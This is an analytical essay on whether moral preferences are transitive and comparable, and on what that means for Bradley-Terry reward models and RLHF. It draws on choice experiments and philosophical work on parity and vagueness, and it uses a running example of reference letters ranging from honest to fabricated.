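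The best-known evidence of cycles comes from choices about money. In 1969 Amos Tversky had eight students choose between pairs of gambles from a list of five, in which a bigger prize came with a smaller chance of winning. Neighboring gambles differed in their chance of winning by only 1 in 24, so a student might ignore that difference and choose the bigger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was too large to ignore. Each student judged each of the ten pairs 20 times.

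People often change their answer when they see the same pair again, so Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. On this rule, transitivity means that a student who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also choose A over C at least half the time. Some students violated this condition, which is called weak stochastic transitivity.

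Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, counted 110 studies published after 1985 that report the experiment as showing violations of transitivity or of rational choice in general. They object that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a circular preference. In their example, a student regularly offers a professor two meeting places, and the professor always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in three buildings, and the order of the alumni center, the library and the coffee shop by distance is different from each. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but over many weeks she prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

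They propose a different test, which allows a person's ordering to change from one occasion to the next but requires it to be transitive each time. If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, at most 10% of occasions can break the first preference and at most another 10% the second. On the remaining 80%, the person must prefer A to C. In general,

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

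For the 70% cycle, the left side is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, so no mixture of transitive orderings could have produced it. A cycle of two-thirds majorities is exactly at the limit.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke an inequality of this kind, but only one did so by more than chance could explain. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Only one student produced significant violations, in two of the three sets. In simulations, their test detected about 77% of randomly generated patterns that broke the rule, so it probably didn't miss many large violations. A 2005 Bayesian reanalysis of Tversky's data supported his conclusion, but it left out models in which a person's ordering varies.

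Regenwetter and colleagues also warn against simply counting cycles. If someone ranks 102 items consistently but reverses the top and bottom ones, that one answer creates 100 cycles. Forced choices can also create cycles, because people have to answer even when they are indifferent between the options or cannot rank them. Someone who flips a coin for each pair among three options will produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Telling real cycles from accidental ones therefore requires repeated judgments. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 people judge each problem four times, whereas a typical preference dataset has one judgment per pair.

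### Transitivity in moral judgment

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* applies this approach to moral preferences, comparing three accounts of why a person's moral choices vary. In the first, the person has one fixed transitive ordering and sometimes answers against it, but less than half the time for any pair. The second is the same but allows only a low error rate. In the third, the person's ordering varies but is always transitive, like the professor's.

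The choices of all 28 participants were consistent with the first and third accounts. The second did poorly, so people's moral choices don't closely follow a fixed ranking with an occasional slip. The first is lenient because it allows error rates of almost 50%, which Regenwetter and colleagues consider unsatisfying in a theory of choice. The third is more demanding, and a statistical comparison that penalizes flexible models favored it. A sample of 28 can't show that moral cycles are rare in the wider population, but if they were common, at least a few participants should have had them. *Testing transitivity using inequality-constrained inference* (Huang, 2024), a dissertation that Regenwetter supervised, also concludes that people's moral preferences are largely transitive.

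*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average. Unstable preferences can still be transitive. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* studied people with damage to a brain region involved in valuing options. Even their choices among artworks, brands and gambles fit a model in which preferences vary but remain transitive.

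The largest study of consistency in moral judgment used a dilemma about war. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win should end the fighting. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, 4 million soldiers would die if the country bombed nobody, 2 million would die if it killed 1 million civilians, and none would die if it killed 2 million. Participants chose the option they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios with different numbers, then repeated the task with a change in the story.

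The researchers counted contradictions, in which a person's choices implied that one outcome was more right than another and also that it was not. Some contradictions appear only when several choices are combined, as in a cycle. Up to 152 contradictions were possible, and simulated participants who chose at random had a median of 61. In the basic version of the story, 71% of the real participants had none, and 94% had seven or fewer.

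Participants who always killed as few civilians as possible, or always saved as many lives as possible, could hardly contradict themselves, so the results for those who sometimes chose a compromise between the two are more telling. In the basic version, 59% of this group had no contradictions and 92% had seven or fewer. Simulated participants who responded to the numbers as real ones did on average, but made each choice independently, had a median of 45 contradictions. Many people apparently weighed civilians' lives against soldiers' lives consistently, as a single score requires.

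The weight given to civilians' lives changed with the story. In a formula fitted to the average answers, it was 0.61 out of 1 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. A reward model can accommodate this, because its score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Judgments that are consistent within one task can still change with the task, which fits the suggestion by Landy and colleagues that people construct some moral judgments on the spot.

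But the war dilemma is a favorable case for transitivity because the options differed only in two numbers, both counts of lives. Comparing a loyal answer with a candid one is harder than comparing 2 million deaths with 3 million. Participants also usually chose from three or more options at once, so the study doesn't show that they would have been equally consistent when comparing options in pairs.

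### What Bradley-Terry requires beyond transitivity

None of these experiments tested the Bradley-Terry model, which demands far more than transitive preferences. Statisticians distinguish several conditions, and *CurmElo*, a paper on rankings from forced choices, lists three of them as weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. They differ in what they imply about A and C when judges prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 80% of the time:

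| Condition | Share who must prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Varying but transitive orderings | At least 70% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 80%, the smaller of the two shares |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 90%, the larger of the two shares |
| Bradley-Terry model | 97.3%, from odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1 |

The moral experiments support at most the first two rows. Someone could pass both tests and still prefer A to C only 75% of the time, which no Bradley-Terry model could reproduce.

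How much this matters depends on which condition fails. Suppose a judge has a fixed moral ranking of three acts but gives the opposite answer 15% of the time, whichever two are compared. That rate is within the range for the controversial kidney cases. The judge prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C 85% of the time each, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, 85% for each neighboring pair implies 97% for A over C. The model's best fit to all three pairs ranks the acts correctly but gets the distances between them wrong, predicting 78% for each neighboring pair and 92% for A over C.

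More generally, if strong stochastic transitivity holds and the data contain every pair equally often, the fitted ranking matches the majority preference in every pair, because a preferred option does at least as well as its rival against every other option. Without that condition, the ranking itself can be wrong. The letters in Xing's example satisfy the first three conditions in the table but fail the fourth, because the honest letter beats the fraudulent one only 60% of the time, while the exaggerated letter beats the fraudulent one 88% of the time.

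Thurstone's crime scale ranked rape as worse than homicide, although a small majority called homicide worse when comparing the two directly. This may be a real violation of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that homicide be judged worse than each other offense at least as often as rape was. Even if chance explains the reversal, the scale shows how a fitted score can reverse a direct moral comparison without any judge having circular preferences.

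### Can "morally better" run in a circle?

A few philosophers, chiefly Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, think that some moral cycles may be correct, rather than a flaw in people's choices or in the method of collecting them. One kind of case involves a long series of small steps. Two years of severe pain seem worse than one year of very slightly more intense pain. Doubling the duration again while easing the pain a little seems to make things worse again, and so on. After enough steps, the pain is a mild ache that lasts for many lifetimes, yet many people would judge that better than the original year of agony.

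If that judgment is right, adding up small differences can put the two ends of a scale in the wrong order. Thurstone's method adds up differences this way whenever it uses borderline cases to connect a minor offense to a grave one.

Temkin traces the belief in transitivity to the idea that each outcome has a value that stays the same whatever one compares it with. He argues that some moral considerations matter only in certain comparisons. The differences between people's judgments in separate and joint evaluation are what one would expect if he were right, but they could equally be mistakes.

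*Sources of transitivity* (Muñoz 2022) shows that to rule out cycles, values must be fixed and must also fit on a single line. A reward model builds in both assumptions because it scores each answer separately with one number. Muñoz's cycles arise when values have several dimensions that are not simply added together. One of his examples, borrowed from Handfield, ranks two people by height if their heights differ by at least two inches and by weight otherwise.

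A similar rule could easily appear in instructions to annotators, who might have to choose the more honest answer unless the two are about equally honest, and then choose the more helpful one. Say that a gap of less than 2 points counts as about equal:

| Letter | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 3 |
| Y | 7 | 5 |
| Z | 6 | 7 |

Y beats X and Z beats Y, because each is more helpful than its rival and nearly as honest. But X beats Z, because a 2-point gap in honesty is decisive. An annotator who followed the instructions perfectly would therefore produce a cycle. Tversky's gambles encouraged similar reasoning, with the chance of winning in place of honesty.

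Almost every philosopher who discusses transitivity accepts it, and the usual defense in economics is the money pump, which *Sources of transitivity* explains in a footnote. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who currently has C, should be willing to pay a little to exchange C for B, then B for A, then A for C, which leaves them where they started with less money. This is a strong reason not to act on circular preferences, but it concerns what a rational person should prefer and doesn't directly show that moral betterness can't be circular.

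*Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post replying to Temkin, offers a defense more relevant to preference data. It assumes that most human choices look like transitive preferences plus error, which the experiments on gambles and moral choices broadly support. It concludes that when a particular set of moral intuitions forms a cycle, the best explanation is that one of them is mistaken, even if some real moral cycles exist. On this view, forcing the comparisons onto one scale is an advantage because it uses the whole dataset to correct individual errors.

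The argument is persuasive for close calls, where people often give different answers on different days. It is weaker for the series of pains, where people may be confident about every step and about how the two ends compare. It also doesn't show which judgment is mistaken. A Bradley-Terry model spreads the correction across the loop according to how often each pair appears in the data, and that frequency is unrelated to which intuition is most likely to be wrong.

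Muñoz himself doubts the rules that generate cycles. Preferring whatever wins on most dimensions ignores how large the wins are, so trivial advantages in two respects would outweigh a disaster in a third. The honesty rule has a similar defect, since a gap of 1.9 points makes no difference but a gap of 2 decides the preference. Replacing it with a fixed exchange rate between honesty and helpfulness removes the cycle, though a deontologist might object that this lets enough helpfulness compensate for any amount of dishonesty. Muñoz leaves open whether some more plausible rule would still produce a cycle.

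### Consistent judges, circular majorities

Even if every individual had a perfectly transitive moral ranking, a group of them might not. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785, and it can arise with only three annotators. For the reference letters, A is the honest letter, B is the polite refusal and C is the exaggerated letter:

| Annotator's view | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
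| Candor comes first, and an honest letter at least helps | A | B | C |
| Faint praise betrays a friend, so decline or be generous | B | C | A |
| Friends should help, honestly if possible but generously if it matters more | C | A | B |

The first and third annotators prefer the honest letter to the refusal. The first and second prefer the refusal to the exaggerated letter. The second and third prefer the exaggerated letter to the honest one. Each majority is two to one, so the log-odds for each pair are ln 2, or 0.69, and they add up to 2.08 around the loop. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model gives the three responses equal scores. Training a language model on those scores doesn't change its relative odds of producing each response, although no annotator considers the three equally good.

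These percentages match the professor's, with three people in place of three teaching days. If a dataset doesn't record who made each choice, researchers can't tell whether one annotator's preferences changed or three annotators with stable preferences disagreed. More data from the same people would only confirm the cycle.

How often such cycles occur depends on how people disagree. If three judges rank three answers at random, the chance of a majority cycle is 1 in 18, or 5.6%. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) cites a result that with three judges, the chance of a cycle somewhere approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. Real judges share many moral views, which makes cycles less likely. With an odd number of judges, a cycle among three answers is impossible if at least one of the three is nobody's last choice. Judges who differ only in how strict they are usually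 meet that condition. In the table, every letter is somebody's last choice because the annotators disagree about what makes a letter bad.

Xiao and colleagues also show that reward modeling works better on non-transitive data than one might expect. Developers usually collect only one judgment per pair, so each recorded preference is all or nothing. If such data covered every pair, the Bradley-Terry model would in effect rank answers by how many rivals each one beat. An answer that beat all the others would come first, even if there were cycles among the rest. But with one annotator per pair, the recorded winner may depend on who judged that pair. If one of the three annotators were picked at random for each pair of letters, the judgments would form a cycle only a third of the time. Otherwise they would form a definite ranking that the group doesn't hold.

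When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote first and training on the result. This would fix Xing's example, because the honest letter wins both of its votes and the exaggerated letter wins only one. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote. Majority voting also doesn't resolve a true majority cycle, where each letter wins once and loses once.

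Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the sum of squared log-odds unexplained, significantly more than the roughly 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, where good and bad answers can be hard to tell apart. Xing cautions that pooling votes from many people and prompts can itself create cycles, so the result doesn't show that limited attention caused them.

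In the Arena data, the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for chance. The three annotators' cycle loses 0.082 bits, more than 60 times the chance-adjusted loss. But the Arena result concerns the average performance of whole language models, and averaging over thousands of prompts could hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

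The objection from cycles is weak for a single judge. Most people who have taken a careful test made choices that fit transitive preferences, and the few apparent cycles may be errors that a score should smooth over. Uneven attention is a more serious worry, because it can reverse a ranking even when every majority is correct. A crowd can produce cycles even if every judge in it is consistent, and moral questions that set loyalty against candor are a likely place to find them. These cycles should mostly affect answers that thoughtful people rank differently. If a majority prefers every other letter to the one with invented credentials, that letter can't be part of a majority cycle, however much the annotators disagree about the rest.

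## What if two options cannot be ranked, or one is ruled out?

People's choices can be free of cycles even if some of them don't reflect a ranking. In a forced choice, a judge who can't say whether the honest letter is better than the polite refusal has to pick one anyway, and that pick is recorded the same way a preference would be. If many judges can't say, their picks may split almost evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model turns an even split into equal scores.

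### What an even split can mean

Suppose 100 judges compare the two letters and 50 choose each. The letters may be equally good. The judges may lack a deciding fact, such as whether this employer treats a refusal as a warning. Half may put loyalty to the friend first, and half caution toward the employer. Or each judge may find the letters incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either, and pick one arbitrarily.

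Training produces the same scores in all four situations. When the scores are equal, every choice pushes the gap with a strength of 0.5, so the 50 pushes one way cancel the 50 pushes the other way. Another 1,000 comparisons would make the percentage more precise without explaining it. That takes other evidence:

| Reason for the even split | If one letter becomes slightly better | What would help identify the reason |
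|---|---|---|
| Equal value | Nearly everyone chooses the improved letter | The response to the improvement |
| Ignorance | The split may persist | Judges agree once they learn the missing fact |
| Disagreement | The split may persist | The same people favor the same letter every time |
| Incommensurability | The split may persist | Judges remain torn when they know everything relevant |

Two offenses can get similar scores even when people disagree much more about one of them. Gorsuch (1938), in *A Scale of Seriousness of Crimes*, used Thurstone's method to scale 16 offenses from the answers of psychologists, clergymen, police officers and other professionals. Sodomy, then a crime, scored 3.15 and larceny scored 2.95. But Gorsuch also measured how much the respondents disagreed about each offense, and the figure for sodomy (1.26) was four times that for larceny (0.31). He noted that the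 seriousness of sodomy was controversial, unlike that of theft. A reward model would keep the scores but lose the measure of disagreement.

The same ambiguity affects an AI system's own output. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a system could not detect hard choices by noticing when it gives two options equal probabilities, because uncertainty and equal value produce the same pattern. A single recorded choice is ambiguous too. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have been torn at first and then formed a preference by thinking it over.

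### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have a test for telling equal value from incommensurability, and Ronald de Sousa used an early form of it in 1974. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, illustrates it with desserts. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Someone improves the pie by adding whipped cream, but you still don't find it better than the sorbet. The original pie and the sorbet can't have been equally tasty, because anything better than one of two equals must also be better than the other. So the original pie was neither better nor worse than the sorbet, nor equally good.

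The Bradley-Terry model rules out this combination of judgments. Call the honest letter A and the refusal B, and let A+ be the honest letter with one more true example of the friend's good work. Suppose judges split evenly between A and B, and 95% prefer A+ to A. Then

$$r_A = r_B, \qquad r_{A+} - r_A = \ln 19 \approx 2.94, \qquad P(A+ \succ B) = \sigma(2.94) = 0.95.$$

The model must predict that 95% will also prefer A+ to the refusal. But a judge who was torn between writing a letter and declining to write one may be just as torn after the extra example. If the judges still split evenly, no set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives A+ a score of 0.66, B a score of 0 and A a score of −0.66:

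| Comparison | Share choosing the first option | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ or A | 95% | 79% |
| A+ or B | 50% | 66% |

The fitted model ranks the refusal between the two versions of the letter, although the judges had no majority preference between the refusal and either version. If the dataset lacks the comparison between A+ and B, as it easily could, nothing corrects the original prediction of 95%. Best-of-N sampling would then always pick the improved letter over the refusal, so one extra example of good work would determine whether the letter gets written.

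The tests of transitivity in moral choice would not have detected this problem. A judge might rank the refusal above both versions of the letter half the time and below both the other half. Each ranking is transitive, so the judge would pass the test that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed, but the judge's choices would still split evenly between the refusal and each version of the letter.

Thurstone's general formula, which allows a separate spread for each pair, can nearly reproduce this pattern with ordinary scores, so the pattern does not prove that the letters are incommensurable. Suppose A and B are equally good and A+ is better than both by 0.1. A+ and A are versions of the same letter and easy to compare, so the spread might be 0.06, and 95% of judges would choose A+. The letter A+ and the refusal B are much harder to compare, so the spread might be 1, and only 54% would choose A+.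 Telling 54% from an even split would take more than 600 judgments. On this explanation, A+ is better than the refusal, but many judges fail to see it.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives two replies to this objection. The first is that people sometimes know everything relevant. If you compare a cup of coffee with a cup of tea and conclude that neither tastes better to you, it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The second concerns judgments on which nobody has the authority you have over your own tastes. A hiring committee reads everything two philosophers have written, consults outside experts, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang says the committee has positive evidence for its conclusion, and anyone who thinks such committees are always wrong has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

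The first reply is convincing for drinks but not for the letters, because no judge has the final word on which letter is morally better. The second weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, since a careful committee can still miss a small difference. *Hard Choices* adds that people don't need to know that neither option is better. They only need enough confidence for the decision at hand, and they need more when wondering whether they left a baby in the car than when wondering whether they left the kitchen lights on. By that standard, judges could reasonably call two reference letters incommensurable on weaker evidence than a decision about someone's life would require.

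### Parity or vagueness?

Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way of comparing alongside better, worse and equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and she supposes that neither was more creative and that they weren't equally creative. She then imagines a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to the very bad "Talentlessi", each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is clearly more creative. A slight change in one respect surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so working back up the line, Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

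Chang acknowledges that this looks like the ancient paradox in which removing one grain at a time never stops a heap from being a heap. That paradox arises because the word "heap" is vague, and Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks that hard choices also arise from vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with colors ranging from bluish purple to pure red. Colors at the purple end are definitely less red than the orange, and those at the red end are definitely redder. For some in between, there is no definite answer, because "redder than" is vague. The phrase could be made precise in many ways, called sharpenings, and a claim is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On this view, the honest letter is better than the refusal on some sharpenings of "better" and worse on others.

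Broome's main evidence is that comparisons change gradually. As an option improves, it seems to compare more and more favorably with its rival, even while neither is definitely better. A zone in which neither option is better and they definitely aren't equal would interrupt that progress, because every option in the zone would stand in the same relation to the rival. Broome admits that this is inconclusive and that a principle he once used to rule out such zones has counterexamples. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on his argument that vagueness leaves no room for true incommensurability.

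The two accounts have different consequences for reward models. If options can be on a par, scores get the order of the options wrong, as well as the distances between them. *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that giving each option a range of values, and treating overlapping ranges as a gap in the ranking, can't represent parity either.

If Broome is right, each sharpening is a ranking that could have its own scores, and the mistake is to use only one set of scores. Suppose judges settle a vague comparison by adopting a sharpening at random. A small improvement to the honest letter would then change the result on a few sharpenings, so judges might choose it over the refusal 55% of the time instead of 50%. The Bradley-Terry model would still be wrong, because it predicts a jump to 95%. But we would also expect roughly 55% if the judges were merely bad at comparing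 unlike letters, so choices alone are unlikely to settle the philosophical dispute.

### When people decline to compare

Forced choices hide how often people would rather not compare. Gorsuch's survey offers rare evidence of this reluctance because he sent his questionnaire by mail and people could ignore it. Of the 158 professionals he contacted, 80 returned it. Another 13 sent letters explaining why they thought the questions could not be answered, and many were unable or unwilling to compare crimes without knowing the circumstances of each case. Only 3 of 18 members of the judiciary returned the questionnaire, compared with 14 of 19 psychologists. Some judges may just have been busy, but the difference at least suggests that people whose work involves weighing the details of individual crimes were much less willing to rank crimes by name.

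These refusals are better evidence of missing information than of incommensurability. Someone who can't say whether "assault" is worse than "burglary" might answer easily after hearing about a particular case of each. Evidence that people's preferences do have gaps comes from other research. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as showing that incomplete preferences are "not just possible, but actual". *Hard Choices* cites work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make the judgments on which the small-improvement argument depends. Neither claim establishes how common such gaps are in the moral comparisons annotators face.

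Other people decline because they regard a value as sacred. *Hard Choices* illustrates the appeal of this view with a parent who values children and beach holidays in the same unit. Twenty holidays might then make up for losing one child, and ten for losing a more troublesome one. Most parents would find this calculation repellent. But the paper points out that things can be ranked without a common unit. A lifetime achievement contributes more to a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie, even though no unit measures both. Sacred values are therefore a reason to distrust the distances between scores, but they don't by themselves show that some options can't be ranked.

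When a rule excludes an option, the options can still be ranked. Someone who thinks that inventing credentials is always wrong ranks the refusal above the fraudulent letter, however well written the letter is or likely to get the friend the job. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. For any fixed set of answers, scores can imitate such a rule if the penalty for breaking it is larger than everything else combined. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't ensure a penalty that large, because training stops at some finite gap between the scores, and further improvements to the fraudulent letter could raise its score by more than that gap.

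It is less clear how absolute such rules are in practice. The protected values that Bartels studied are supposed to hold however great the benefit, but they lost their influence once people saw a harmful decision beside the alternative. Probability also seems to matter. Wang describes a car that could arrive slightly earlier by accepting a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian. No decent driver would accept that, but most people who would refuse are willing to drive to work, which carries a tiny risk to pedestrians. Their rule may never have been absolute, or it may cover only serious risks. A set of comparisons in which every harm is certain would give a reward model no information about the level of risk at which the rule stops applying.

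### Does acting reveal a ranking?

Gorsuch was impatient with people who wouldn't compare crimes. Courts and prisons seldom have more information than he had provided, he wrote, "yet a judgment must be made." Developers can say the same about a chatbot, which has to write something when a user asks for a reference letter. They could also cite the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that a person's choice shows which option they rank higher. If that is right, a system that acts always has a ranking, and a single score only makes that ranking explicit.

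The first part of this argument is correct, but the second is not. Broome's counterexample adapts the case of Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, who had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French. In Broome's version, the student can leave by a fairly safe route on the first day, but he decides to stay. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he decides to go. If each choice revealed a ranking, he would rank the dangerous journey above staying and staying above the safe journey. But he obviously thinks the safe journey is better than the dangerous one. He could have changed his mind overnight, but he could also have been torn on both days. Broome points out that a person can rationally choose between two options without thinking that either is better. Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophers' fable, starved because it couldn't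 do this, which Broome calls a failure of rationality.

Broome's account explains why the student's two choices together still look like a mistake. On every sharpening, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey, so one of the choices was wrong, even if there is no answer to which one. The student could also avoid the mistake by remembering his earlier decision. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a rule against accepting anything worse than an option already turned down, which protects a person with incomplete preferences from being exploited through a series of trades. Following it, the student would have to stay on the second day, without ever ranking his mother against the war. A reward model that scores each answer on its own can't apply the rule, because it has no record of the options the system has rejected.

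Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is reasonable for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They object to using one in systems with wider influence, such as an assistant that advises people on their careers over many years. Some users have no settled preference between, say, more political freedom and more material security, and a system with a complete ranking would reliably steer them one way. Having to act doesn't require such a ranking, because an adviser who is torn can suggest each course some of the time, which avoids pushing everyone in the same direction.

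Wang describes two limits of current AI systems. They can't identify hard choices, and even if they could, they couldn't resolve one by deliberating until they had a preference, as Sartre's student might have done by deciding what kind of person to be. Wang leaves open whether developers should try to overcome the second limit, because that would require systems that can change their own objectives, which could be dangerous. Wang considers an arbitrary pick entirely appropriate for a choice between two holiday cities. But even when a system has to act, if it can't identify hard choices, it can't flag that a pick was arbitrary, or hand the choice to a person when there is time.

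Scoring each value separately isn't enough to identify hard choices. A system could refuse to rank two options whenever each is better in some respect, but it would then refuse to rank preventing the Holocaust against eating a piece of cake, to use Wang's example. Wang suggests combining several reward models that give the values slightly different weights. If all of them favor one option, the system has a preference, and if they conflict, the choice is hard. With made-up scores out of 10, it might work like this:

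| Response | Helpfulness | Caution | Total with 40% weight on helpfulness | Total with 60% weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest letter | 8 | 5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Honest letter with an extra example | 8.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Polite refusal | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Exaggerated letter | 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The two reward models disagree about the honest letter and the refusal, and the extra example doesn't change that, so the method passes the small-improvement test. Both models put the exaggerated letter last. But if a third model gave helpfulness a weight of 70%, the exaggerated letter would beat the refusal by 6.6 to 5.5, and the system would treat the choice between deception and a polite refusal as hard. Someone therefore has to decide which weights are permissible, and pairwise preferences don't contain that information. Wang presents the method as a concept and has not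 tested it. He also doubts that adding "incommensurable" as a survey answer would produce better data, because most respondents would struggle to distinguish it from "equal" or "not sure".

Spizzirri (2026) makes the broadest argument in *The Specification Trap*. Following Isaiah Berlin, he holds that values such as liberty, mercy and honesty have no common measure, so no weighting of them is correct and better data can't reveal one. He argues that keeping the values separate doesn't solve the problem, because the system must eventually act, and then it must use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or hand the decision to a person. In his view, a hidden weighting brings back the common measure, an arbitrary pick gives up the claim to follow human values, and asking a person at every decision is impractical.

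His objection to arbitrary picks is too strong. The lack of a single correct set of weights doesn't make all weights equally acceptable, just as the lack of a common unit doesn't make apple pie as valuable as a lifetime achievement. A system that picked at random between the honest letter and the refusal, but never wrote the exaggerated one, would still largely follow human values. Handing over the decision is also less impractical when the choice is rare or the user is already in the conversation. A chatbot could ask whether the friend would prefer a modest, honest letter or none, although the friend can't answer for the employer.

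## When does the loss change what a trained model does?

A chatbot trained on pairwise preferences may behave well even though its reward model's scores have no cut-off for acceptability. Whether the missing cut-off matters depends largely on how developers use the scores. The usual form of RLHF only compares answers to the same prompt, and a cut-off makes no difference to that comparison. The missing cut-off matters when every available answer is bad, or when developers compare scores from different prompts. Adding several scores together causes a separate problem.

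### Why the constant cancels in training

In the ideal result of RLHF, the chance that the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}},$$

where π₀ is the starting model's chance of giving that answer and β again sets the penalty for drifting from that model. Adding a constant *c* to every score for a prompt multiplies the numerator and each term of the denominator by e^(c/β), which cancels. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting the result.

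Suppose the starting model usually writes dishonest reference letters:

| Letter | Score | Starting model | Trained with β = 1 | Trained with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 6% | 33% | 71% |
| Polite refusal | 1 | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| Exaggerated | 0 | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| Invented credentials | −2 | 24% | 2% | 0.1% |

Scores of 102, 101, 100 and 98 would give the same percentages. Even a developer who knew where the moral cut-off was, and moved the zero there, would end up with the same chatbot. This is the best defense of pairwise preferences, because the most common training method would not use the missing information.

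The sizes of the gaps do matter, however. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β, and cuts the share of exaggerated letters from 45% to 13%. The problem that gaps measure agreement among judges therefore carries over to training. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 99% of judges prefer one answer to a reference answer, and 99.9% prefer a second answer to the same reference. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by about 10, although a person might hardly notice the difference.

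The formula also never rules out an answer. A low score makes invented credentials rare, but only an infinitely low score would reduce their probability to zero.

### When the right order is enough

Best-of-N sampling needs even less information, because it always returns the top-scoring answer. The honest letter is returned whether the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and −2 or 900, 3, 2.9 and −50. It would therefore not matter here that a Bradley-Terry scale puts stealing a pencil halfway to murder. This is why Sun and colleagues argue that a correct ranking is enough. They compare reward models with classifiers, which are often overconfident but still useful because their answers are accurate.

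This argument applies better to selection than to training. The two sets of scores above lead to the same choice of letter, but using them in the RLHF formula would produce very different chatbots.

There is good evidence that ranking ability matters for selection. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 answers to each question in a large set, mostly about mathematics, code, facts and following instructions. They then had 113 reward models each pick the best answer. The reward models' benchmark scores, which mainly measure how often they rank a correct answer first, correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

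The same benchmark predicted performance less well for RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained chatbots with 17 reward models and found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could produce similarly good chatbots. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different starting models, even if the reward model scored high. A moderately accurate ranking may therefore be enough for training, at least on tasks like these, none of which was specifically about morality.

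Developers can't assume the ranking is correct, though. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines how 13 reward models and a length-based rule each chose among 32 answers to questions from five benchmarks. It compares them with a rule that always returns the answer with the same number, such as the seventh, with the number chosen in hindsight to give the best result. Since the numbering is arbitrary, this rule should beat a random pick by only a few percentage points. It still did better in 30 of the 70 tests.

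### A refusal as the reference point

Defenders of pairwise comparisons can also argue that these contain a cut-off, because a chatbot can always decline. If judges compare a refusal with the other answers, any answer that ranks below the refusal is worse than declining, so the chatbot shouldn't write it. Subtracting the refusal's score from all four scores gives 1 for the honest letter, 0 for the refusal, −1 for the exaggerated letter and −3 for the one with invented credentials. Both dishonest letters score below zero, although no judge had to call either of them unacceptable.

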